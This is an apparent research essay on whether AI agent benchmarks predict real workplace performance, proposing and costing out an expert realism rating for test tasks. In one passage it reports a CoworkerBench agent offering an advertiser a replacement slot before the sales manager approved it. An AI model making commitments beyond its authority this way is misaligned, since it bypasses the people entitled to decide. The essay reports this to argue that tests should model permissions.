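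High reliability is also hard to measure. Employers rarely want an agent that succeeds only half the time, but METR explains that estimating the length of task that agents complete 99% of the time would take many more tasks, all of them very short. On a time-horizon curve with a slope of 1, an agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50% success has a horizon of about seven minutes at 99%. It is difficult to time people accurately on such short tasks, and even a few faulty tests would make a 99% success rate unattainable.

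AI companies have begun to measure agents on their own employees' work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on tasks assigned by employees than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that the time horizons implied by benchmarks, at 80% success, are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's.

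Even if these ratios are right, they may only partly reflect how well agents cope with real work. Employees know their company's code, so if the internal horizons are based on employees' times, they will be shorter, just as maintainers' times are shorter than contractors'. If the difference is a factor of 5 to 18, as at METR, accounting for it would reduce the 33-fold gap to about 2- to 7-fold.

Measuring horizons at 80% success may also exaggerate the gap. With a slope of 1, an agent's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, but with a slope of 0.5 it is a sixteenth. If success declines more gradually with task length at work than on benchmarks, the 80% horizons could differ by a factor of four even if the 50% horizons were the same. Comparing horizons at both success rates, with the same kind of person doing the timing, would show how much of the gap remains.

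### Does a gap show that realistic tests predict better?

These comparisons differ in what they change:

| Comparison | Different tasks? | Different grading? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench tests and maintainers | No | Yes | Acceptance 24 points lower than the test score, after adjustment |
| Automatic tests and full review at METR, 2025 | No | Yes | 38% of attempts passed, but none of the 15 reviewed was ready to merge |
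| Remote Labor Index, AI judge and people | No | Yes | 17.9% and 6.3% for GPT-5.5 |
| METR's benchmark tasks and its own issues | Yes | Yes | Agents' results fitted contractors' times, not maintainers' |
| Epoch's index and its staff tasks | Yes | Yes | A near tie on the index and a 17-point difference at work |

The evidence is strongest for grading, because three studies changed the grader and kept everything else the same. There is less evidence about the tasks themselves. Hua and Lian's pharmaceutical study changed the available files but kept the grading the same, and it found a smaller difference of about 9 points. These figures come from different agents and kinds of work, so we can't conclude from them that grading generally matters more. But if a company already has reasonably authentic coding tasks, having maintainers review some of the solutions is probably a better first step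 than making the tasks messier.

None of these studies tests whether a more realistic benchmark would better predict how agents do at real work. If maintainers accept fewer solutions than pass the benchmark, the scores are too high, but they can still rank agents correctly if maintainers accept the same fraction of every agent's passing solutions.

In practice, the fraction varies. It was lower for GPT-5 than for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the AI judge for freelance work went from accurate to two or three times too generous within a few model releases. This variation is a reason to expect realistic tests to predict better, because they would need less correction. But nobody in these studies tested that by rating tasks for realism beforehand and then checking whether results on the higher-rated ones were closer to results at work.

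The studies also used few agents, with five models in the merge study and six in Epoch's November test. With six agents, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If a tidy benchmark correlated with real work at 0.6 and a messy one at 0.8, neither result would be significant, and a study this small couldn't show that the messy one predicted real work better.

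## How could a realism rating be built and validated?

Because there are few agents to compare but thousands of test tasks, researchers could rate many tasks for realism, then check whether agents' scores on the higher-rated tasks are closer to their results at work. They would first need a rating that different people apply in the same way.

*Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018) explains how health and social researchers build measurement scales. They define what they want to measure, write questions about it, try them out and drop the weak ones. Then they test the scale's reliability and validity. A realism rating needs the definition first because people will readily score a task's realism without having agreed on what realism is.

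Boateng and colleagues also advise checking that no existing measure would be suitable. The closest candidate comes from studies of how people search for information, in which participants get an invented reason to look something up. Crescenzi and Li (2022), in *Assessing Realism in Simulated Work Tasks*, ended a study of decision-making with a few "realism check" questions. Participants reported that they could imagine themselves in the scenario, in which they made recommendations for a friend. Professionals who have just done a test task could answer similar questions in a minute. But a programmer could easily imagine working on both the export repair and the customer's complaint, so the questions would screen out little besides absurd tasks.

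### Naming the job

The first step is to name the work that the task represents. An O*NET occupation is a good start, but raters also need to know the kind of employer, how experienced the worker is, and who receives the result. For example, the messy task might represent the work of a support engineer at a fifty-person software company who knows the product, hasn't dealt with this customer before, and replies to customers directly.

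Some tasks will fail at this step. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, GPT-5 found no valid place in O*NET's list of occupations for about 9% of benchmark tasks. Those tasks may still be useful tests, but nobody can say how realistic they are.

### Choosing the dimensions

Boateng and colleagues recommend taking questions from both existing theory and people with direct experience. For agent tasks, the theory comes from organizational psychology, and METR's messiness factors come partly from watching agents fail. For each of Kwa and colleagues' factors, the table lists the nearest counterpart in Wood, Campbell, Perrow or Breaugh and Colihan, along with a proposed dimension for the rating. "None" means these four sources have no close counterpart.

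| METR factor | Nearest counterpart | Proposed dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated scoring criteria | Breaugh and Colihan: performance criteria | Goals and standards |
| Implicit requirements | Breaugh and Colihan: performance criteria | Goals and standards |
| Information seeking | Wood: component complexity (loosely) | Information and methods |
| Novel situation | Perrow: exceptions | Surprises and change |
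| Dynamic environment | Wood: dynamic complexity | Surprises and change |
| Difficult counterfactuals | Campbell: uncertain links between actions and results | Feedback |
| No means of checking | None | Feedback |
| Real-time coordination | Wood: coordinative complexity | Other people |
| Exploited weaknesses | Wood: dynamic complexity (loosely) | Other people |
| Limited resource | None | Cost of mistakes |
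| Not easily resettable | None | Cost of mistakes |
| Irreversible mistakes | None | Cost of mistakes |
| Not purely automatic scoring | None | Grading |
| Real-life source | None | Record as a fact, without a rating |
| Self-modification | None | Leave out, except for AI research |
| Self-improvement | None | Leave out, except for AI research |

Half of METR's factors have no counterpart in the psychologists' work. Most of these concern scoring or the consequences of mistakes, probably because the psychologists were describing what work demands rather than what happens when it goes wrong. METR's list also lacks Perrow's analyzability, Campbell's multiple paths, and Breaugh and Colihan's ambiguity about methods and scheduling, which all fit under information and methods. Campbell's conflicting results fit under goals and standards.

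Tools and permissions should be an eighth dimension, because neither literature's list covers the software an agent has to operate or which decisions are the agent's to make. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) shows why the second matters. Its agents spend a simulated workday in an organization where language models play the colleagues. Eleven models passed an average of 92.8% of the checks that an agent could meet alone, but only 69.7% of those that depended on its relationship to other people. One agent, working as a television programming director, offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. A test that gave the agent authority over every decision could not reveal that mistake.

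The review form for *OfficeTown* (2026), another simulated workplace, offers more ideas. It covers realism, permissions, leaked answers and unnecessary restrictions, as well as whether the objective is clear and the inputs are sufficient. The last two make a test fair, but real requests often lack them. If a realism score gave credit for both, test builders could raise it by making tasks clearer and more complete than real requests.

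### Writing the items

Boateng and colleagues recommend starting with at least twice as many questions as the final scale will have. A final scale with two questions for each of eight dimensions has 16 questions, so the first draft should have at least 32.

They also recommend five answer points for questions that measure more or less of one thing, and seven for questions that run between two opposites. The first format is safer for realism. Raters can score resemblance from 1 to 5, then say separately whether any difference makes the test tidier or messier than the job. A single scale from "much tidier than the job" to "much messier" would put a perfect match in the middle, so if two raters chose one extreme and two chose the other, their average would wrongly indicate a perfect match.

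Here are three sample items with descriptions for points 1, 3 and 5:

| Item | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goals and standards.** How closely do the instructions match what a worker would know at the start? | No real request would specify this much, or this little | They resemble a real request, except on one important point | A worker could receive them unchanged |
| **Other people.** How closely do the people in the test resemble those the worker would deal with? | Someone the work depends on is missing, or behaves as nobody would | They are clearly more helpful or less helpful than real colleagues | They know, share and hold back what real colleagues would |
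| **Grading.** How closely does the grading match the recipient's own judgment? | A pass is weak evidence that the recipient would accept the work | It covers the main result but misses a common reason for rejection | Work passes if the recipient would accept it, and otherwise fails |

Suppose that the export repair stands for work at a company with thorough tests. In the test of the customer's complaint, a program plays the colleague and answers every question instantly and correctly, and an experienced support worker grades the result. A rater might give these scores:

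| Item | Tidy task | Messy task |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and standards | 4 (tidier than the job): a real request would usually mention who needs the export | 5: the complaint is a real one, word for word |
| Other people | 5: a programmer would do this repair alone | 2 (tidier than the job): no colleague is this helpful |
| Grading | 2 (tidier than the job): the tests ignore code that a colleague would refuse to maintain | 4: the grader can only guess how this customer would react |
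| Total | 11 | 11 |

Before anyone uses the items, five to seven experts should judge whether each one is relevant. One common statistic is the content validity ratio:

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

Here N is the number of experts and n is the number who call the item essential. If six of seven experts do, the ratio is 2.5 / 3.5, or 0.71. Boateng and colleagues then recommend interviewing 5 to 15 people in two or three rounds and asking them to think aloud as they answer. An interview might show that people read the grading item as a question about how strict the grader is.

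### One trait or an index?

The two tasks have the same total for different reasons. Whether the total means anything depends on how the items relate to realism.

In a trait model, one underlying quality causes the answers to every item. Anxious people, for instance, tend to report both worry and poor sleep. The items should correlate, and dropping one makes the measure less precise without changing what it measures. In an index, the items together make up the quality. Rent and food prices are both part of the cost of living even if they don't rise together, and an index without rent would measure something else. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* (Kruasom, 2026) warns that researchers often look at the correlations first and infer the model from them, when they should start from a definition.

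Realism, as defined here, is mostly an index, because a task can be realistic on one dimension and not on another. For example, putting a company's real files in a test doesn't make the grading realistic. Researchers therefore need to cover every important dimension. Franke, Preacher and Rigdon (2008) quote Bollen and Lennox as saying that "omitting an indicator is omitting a part of the construct". Internal consistency is not a valid test of an index. If eight dimensions had an average correlation of 0.05, Cronbach's alpha would be about 0.30, which would be a serious problem for a scale meant to measure a single trait but no reason to reject an index.

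High correlations between dimensions might be a bad sign, since a rater who likes a task's instructions may score its other dimensions too high. Researchers can check for this by having a different person rate each dimension. If scores for goals and grading correlate at 0.6 when one person rates both, but at 0.1 when different people rate them, most of the correlation comes from raters' general impressions.

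The trait model makes more sense within a dimension. Two questions about how closely the goals match the job should get similar answers, so internal consistency is a reasonable check. Kruasom describes this kind of structure, where the items in each dimension are correlated and the dimensions together form the larger quality.

*Reconsidering Formative Measurement* concludes that indexes are not as attractive as trait measures. One of its concerns is interpretational confounding, in which an index's meaning can drift from its definition depending on which outcome a researcher relates it to. This could easily happen with realism if a researcher chose whichever weights best predicted the gap between tests and work. "Realism" would then mean whatever predicted the gap in that study. Fixing the weights beforehand prevents this.

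Even with fixed weights, adding the scores lets a high score on one dimension offset a low score on another, but authentic files can't make up for a grader that passes bad work. Benchmark builders should therefore publish all eight scores, and researchers should add them up only when a study needs a single number. The separate scores also show how to improve each task. The tidy task needs a person to review the code, and the messy task needs a less helpful colleague.

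### Choosing raters and running a pilot

Raters should know the job firsthand, have no part in building the tasks, and not know how agents did on them. Zhou and colleagues set a good example by having two experts rate 150 tasks, three for each of 50 skills, without knowing which of three methods had produced each task or whether an agent had succeeded. Finding people who know the work seems feasible. The *OfficeTown* project recruited 71 experts in eight fields, and in 98.9% of the 1,011 recorded cases they were familiar or very familiar with the work they reviewed.

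Some raters should do the tasks as well as read them, because it is hard to judge a simulated colleague from a description. For *CoworkerBench*, reviewers who read the tasks along with records of agents' attempts judged the situation realistic in 178 of 198 reviews (90%). Then 54 professionals did 36 of the tasks, some of them several times. They rated realism at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 172 of 254 workdays (68%). The two groups answered different questions, and the professionals worked against a clock that ran eight times faster than real time, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that people who only read a task may miss some of its flaws.

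For training, raters could score ten practice tasks alone and then compare their reasons. After that, they should score the remaining tasks without discussing them, so that their errors stay independent.

Boateng and colleagues suggest a sample of ten respondents per question, or 200 to 300 in all. If 20 draft questions remain after the expert review, 50 tasks with four raters each would provide 200 completed forms. Because these forms would cover only 50 tasks, the pilot would give clearer evidence of how well raters agree than of how the dimensions relate to one another.

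### Estimating reliability and revising

*CoworkerBench* also shows how a yes-or-no question can mislead. Two reviewers judged whether each of 99 tasks was realistic. Both said yes for 82, both said no for 3, and they disagreed about 14. They agreed on 85.9% of the tasks, but Krippendorff's alpha for these counts is only about 0.23. The researchers had picked 100 tasks out of 3,354, so there may have been few real differences left between them. A five-point scale might have shown some of those differences. Reliability depends on the range of tasks being rated, so the pilot should cover the same range as the final rating.

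Dong and colleagues' panel of psychologists gives a rough idea of how reliable realism ratings might be. A single psychologist's overall rating of a task had an implied reliability of 0.54. For ratings of the simulated environments, the panel of three had a reliability of 0.82, which implies 0.60 for a single psychologist.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes minimum alphas of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scores about safety and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system is deployed. A single rater with a reliability of 0.54 would fall below all three. The average of four such raters would reach about 0.82 by the Spearman-Brown formula, but a company that has one employee rate its own tasks should expect 0.54.

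When raters disagree about an item, researchers should ask them why. If they understood the wording differently, the item needs rewriting, and if they imagined different employers, the job description needs more detail. Researchers shouldn't drop an item from an index just because it correlates weakly with the other dimensions. After revising, they should estimate reliability again on new tasks, because the items that did best in the pilot probably did so partly by luck.

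### Do ratings match what workers say about their own tasks?

A realism rating could be valid in two ways. Raters' judgments could match what people in the job say about their own tasks, or higher-rated tasks could show a smaller gap between an agent's test score and its performance at work. Either could hold without the other. For example, raters might describe support work accurately, while agents' scores depend on something no support engineer would notice.

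To test whether raters understand the work, researchers could randomly select two recent assignments from company records for each of 50 support engineers, so that the engineers don't pick the most memorable ones. The engineers would describe their assignments on the eight dimensions, for example how clear the request was and whether they could have undone a mistake. The researchers would then remove names, put these 100 assignments into the same format as 100 test tasks, and shuffle the two sets together. Four support engineers from other companies, who don't know which tasks are real, would describe all 200 and rate their realism.

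If the rating is valid, the raters' descriptions of the real assignments should correlate with those of the people who did them. The correlation can't be perfect, because both sets of descriptions contain errors. Suppose the workers' descriptions have a reliability of 0.69, as when people described the same job twice, and the four raters' descriptions have a reliability of 0.82. The expected correlation would then be only √(0.69 × 0.82), or 0.75, even if the two sets matched perfectly apart from these errors. A correlation of 0.5 would therefore be respectable.

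The real assignments should also get higher realism scores than the test tasks. They probably won't all get 5s, since the written version leaves out what the worker remembered about the customer. If the real assignments scored no higher, either the test tasks would be excellent or the raters couldn't recognize their own kind of work, and the descriptions would help to show which.

People may also forget how confusing a request was once they have worked out what it meant. Company records would provide a check, for example by showing how many messages the engineer sent before starting the work.

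### Do higher-rated tasks show a smaller gap?

Forecasters and safety researchers mostly need the second kind of validity. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) notes that researchers rarely validate benchmarks against the real outcomes the benchmarks are supposed to represent. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes judging an evaluation by how well its ranking of agents predicts their ranking on new tasks, but hasn't yet tested the idea. Such a test needs many agents, which are harder to find than the many tasks needed to study the gap on each task.

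*OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, gives some reason to expect that scores carry over better from a test to a job when the two are alike. Agents can see some of the cases their work must handle, while the rest stay hidden. In one comparison, the three strongest models scored 64 on the visible cases and 48 on the hidden ones. On five of the nine tasks where the visible cases resembled the hidden ones, the gap was at most 3.1 points. On two tasks whose hidden cases involved new machines or new regions, agents predicted scores of 75 to 82 but got 24 to 33. The gap between visible and hidden scores is only indirect evidence about jobs, because both scores come from the same test.

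A better study would recruit several companies and choose test tasks that vary widely in realism, each representing a common kind of assignment. An agent would attempt each test task 20 times, then do 20 real assignments of the same kind with the same tools. The people who receive the work would decide whether to accept it. The gap is the agent's success rate on the test minus its acceptance rate at work. The researchers would have to fix the ratings and weights before seeing any results. They should also separately analyze tasks that raters marked as messier than the job, because the agent may do better at work than on those tests.

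Difficulty could distort the results, because an agent that always fails will have no gap, however unrealistic the test is. The researchers should therefore compare tasks of similar difficulty.

They could also run an experiment on some of the tasks. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) suggests keeping the technical task roughly constant while varying the organizational conditions. For example, the customer's complaint could have one version with a colleague who is always available and right, and another with a colleague who is sometimes busy or wrong. If the second version got a higher rating and had a smaller gap, a difference in subject matter couldn't be the reason.

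*CoworkerBench* is probably the closest existing starting point, because it has realism ratings and agents' results for the same tasks, but it would also need results from real assignments. There is some indirect evidence that people do better at work than on the benchmark. The professionals explained 286 of the checks they had missed, and said they would have met, or probably would have met, 204 of them in their own jobs. For agents, part of the gap between benchmark and real results could be hidden, because the researchers lowered the test scores by keeping only tasks that at least one of four models had failed at least once.

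### How many tasks would the study need?

Suppose the true correlation between realism and the gap is −0.5, so more realistic tasks tend to have smaller gaps. Errors in both measures will make the observed correlation weaker, as they do with hiring tests.

The reliability of the gap depends on the number of attempts. When an agent succeeds about half the time, its success rate over 20 attempts has a standard error of 11 percentage points, and the gap between two such rates has a standard error of 16 points. If the true gaps have a standard deviation of 19 points, the reliability is 0.19² / (0.19² + 0.16²), or about 0.6.

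The expected correlation with one rater per task is then

r = 0.5 × √(0.54 × 0.60) = 0.285

and with four raters it is 0.352. The number of tasks needed is approximately

n = (2.8 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The figure of 2.8 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the correlation at the usual 5% significance level.

| Raters per task | Attempts at the test, and at real work | Reliability of the gap | Expected correlation | Tasks needed |
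|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 each | 0.60 | 0.285 | 94 |
| 4 | 20 each | 0.60 | 0.352 | 61 |
| 4 | 40 each | 0.75 | 0.393 | 48 |

Using four raters instead of one increases the number of ratings from 94 to 244 but reduces the number of real assignments from 1,880 to 1,220. The extra ratings are almost certainly worth collecting, because somebody has to review each assignment and deal with the consequences if the agent does it badly. Doubling the attempts reduces the number of tasks again but raises the number of real assignments to 1,920.

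These numbers are illustrative, and the correlation of 0.5 is a guess. If the true correlation were 0.3, the study would need about 174 tasks even with four raters. It would also need more tasks if most of them had similar ratings. The 36 tasks that professionals did for *CoworkerBench* would be too few in any of these cases.

### Will the ratings go out of date?

Kwa and colleagues chose METR's messiness factors partly to match the weaknesses of one generation of models. A realism rating should stay valid longer, because it compares a test with a job. The export repair will be as realistic a test for next year's agent as it is for this year's, as long as programmers still do such repairs.

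But the job may change, especially if agents take over parts of it, and the test may change too. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found that seven of the failures recorded in its audit came from broken tasks, some of which relied on search engines that no longer worked. It recommends giving each task, its environment and its grader a shared version number, and retiring old versions. Ratings should carry the same version number. This is easy to neglect. *OfficeTown* changed tasks and grading criteria after the experts' review without having people review them again, and the reviews for *CoworkerBench* also covered earlier versions of its tasks.

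The link between ratings and the gap will probably become outdated sooner than the ratings themselves. On *CoworkerBench*, the single-attempt success rate rose from 20.3% for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, to 68.2% for Astra 6.2, released in November. Over a similar period, agents might learn to cope with unhelpful colleagues but not with irreversible mistakes, so different dimensions would predict the gap. Researchers would then need to repeat the work assignments with new agents, but they could keep the old ratings.

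### Could developers game the ratings?

A company that wants a high score could choose lenient raters, publish only its best-rated tasks, or add realistic details that don't affect the work, such as logos and email signatures. An outside group could fairly easily prevent the first two by choosing the raters and sampling the tasks at random. It could also mix in real assignments and obviously artificial tasks, and discard the scores of raters who can't tell them apart.

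Superficial detail is a harder problem, because it may impress even honest raters. Specific descriptions for each score should help, since a logo doesn't help a task meet the standard for a 5 on grading. Some attempts to raise the score would also improve the test, such as replacing an automatic grader with experienced reviewers. To check for gaming, researchers could repeat the gap study on benchmarks built after the rating was published. If high ratings were no longer associated with small gaps, companies would probably have learned to satisfy the raters without making their tests more like work.

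### Why not just measure real work?

The gap study requires measuring how agents perform at work, and a company that can do that might not need a realism rating. I see no good reason for the company to base its own decisions on a rated test instead of a fair sample of its own assignments.

 

But companies rarely see agents tried on a fair sample of their work. People tend to give agents the tasks they expect agents to do well, so a high success rate at work may partly reflect careful delegation. Outsiders also can't easily check results based on one company's private files or compare them with another company's. And some work is too risky to hand to an untested agent. A bank can't let an agent handle real customers' cards just to find out whether it would wrongly unlock them. Safety researchers also need to know what a model can do before it is released.

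In those cases people will rely on tests anyway, and a realism rating could help them decide how far to trust the scores. Whether it does depends on the results of the gap study. If the gaps are as large for higher-rated tasks as for the rest, the profile could still show test builders how their tasks differ from the job, but forecasters would have no reason to give the higher-rated tasks more weight.
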